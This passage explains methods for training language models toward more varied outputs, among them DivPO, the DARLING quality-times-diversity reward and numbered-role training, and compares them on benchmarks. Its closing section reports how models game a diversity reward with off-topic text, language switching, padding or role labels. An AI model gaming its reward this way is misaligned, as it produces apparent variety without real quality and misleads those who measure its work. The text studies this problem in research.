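Another option is to use more than one model. Liu and colleagues scored models by adding up the quality of each different answer in a set of 50 and dividing by the maximum possible total. This is close to NoveltyBench's score for a user with unlimited patience. The best single model of 18 scored 23.8%. Picking the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have raised the score to 33.0%, and a program trained to predict the best model reached 26.3%.

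### Training a model to be more varied

Prompting for variety doesn't change the model, so every user has to know how to do it. Training can make variety the default, and several methods do this by changing which outputs they reward.

Diverse preference optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which answers DPO learns from. Ordinary DPO typically contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. DivPO instead contrasts the most unusual of the answers scoring near the top with the most common of the low-scoring ones. If the mugging joke gets a 9 and appears forty times, while a joke about a latte gets an 8.8 and appears once, DivPO uses the latte joke as the preferred answer.

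On the persona task, this increased the variety of names, cities and jobs by up to 30% over the original model and up to 45.6% over ordinary DPO. A reward model measured quality. Counting unique names is reasonable for this task, but a model could also raise the count with odd spellings.

Another approach multiplies quality by diversity. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* introduced this reward under the name DARLING. An invented example shows why its designers multiply the two instead of adding them, with both on a scale from 0 to 1:

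| Output | Quality | Difference from the others | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mugging joke again | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| A fresh, decent joke | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| Random coffee words | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Both rules put the fresh joke first, but the sum ranks random words above a good joke. The product ranks them last.

In mode-conditioned training, from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the same model answers each prompt six times, under instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6." If an answer's quality passes a threshold, it earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the nearest of the other five. After training, users can include all six roles to get varied answers, or leave them out to get a single answer. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original.

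The same researchers used rival methods to train one model, Qwen3-8B, and compared the methods on NoveltyBench and on a task that involves generating new research papers based on earlier ones. "Variety" here means average embedding distance.

| | NoveltyBench quality | NoveltyBench variety | Research quality | Research variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.58 | 0.22 | 4.25 | 0.16 |
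| DARLING | 5.24 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 0.54 |
| DivPO | 4.87 | 0.38 | 3.96 | 0.23 |
| Numbered roles | 5.47 | 0.47 | 3.96 | 0.18 |

Numbered roles scored highest in both quality and variety on NoveltyBench, but had no advantage over DivPO on research papers. On the research papers, DARLING more than tripled the original model's variety but nearly halved its quality. The DARLING figures come from a competitor's training run, so they may not show the method's best results.

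The results were also worse when Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering. In that setting, numbered roles raised NoveltyBench variety from 0.26 to 0.80, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The paper's main plot doesn't show this trade-off, because its "quality" axis measures accuracy on tests of areas such as maths and general knowledge, run without the roles. The plot shows that training didn't damage the model's general abilities, but not whether the varied answers were good.

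Springer and colleagues intervene earlier, in pretraining. They add short descriptions of features such as topic and setting to the training documents, so the base model learns to write a description before the text. SFT then teaches the model to answer from a given description, but doesn't update how it chooses one. On stories, this closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a 2.5-billion-parameter SFT model and its base model. Only developers who train a model from scratch can use this method.

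Human judges have rated few of these remedies on both quality and variety. People rated the diversity of outputs from verbalized sampling, but the published comparisons of Gacha decoding and numbered roles rely on automatic scores, as does DivPO's persona test. Such scores can differ from human judgments of quality, as when experts and a reward model disagreed sharply about BACo's answers.

### How a model can game a diversity reward

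Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, and a model can easily raise an embedding distance without producing a new idea. It can switch languages, wander off topic, add pages of padding or mention its role number. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied outputs of any version tested, but the model's accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Adding quality to the reward helped only when the weights were well chosen. A diversity weight of 1 improved variety modestly, but a weight of 10 or 100 reduced accuracy with the roles.

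The researchers' final method subtracts points for excessive length, the wrong language and stray labels. These penalties stop only the tricks that someone has thought of. The quality threshold is more general but fairly lenient. The researchers score five answers from the original model and set the threshold at the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. An answer can therefore earn a diversity reward even if it is worse than the original model's average.

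In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. The six roles named six different books, which an automatic count would score as perfect variety. But four of the titles were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. All four are real novels, but *The Night Fire* is a doubtful answer to the question, and the roles seem to be repeating a new pattern.
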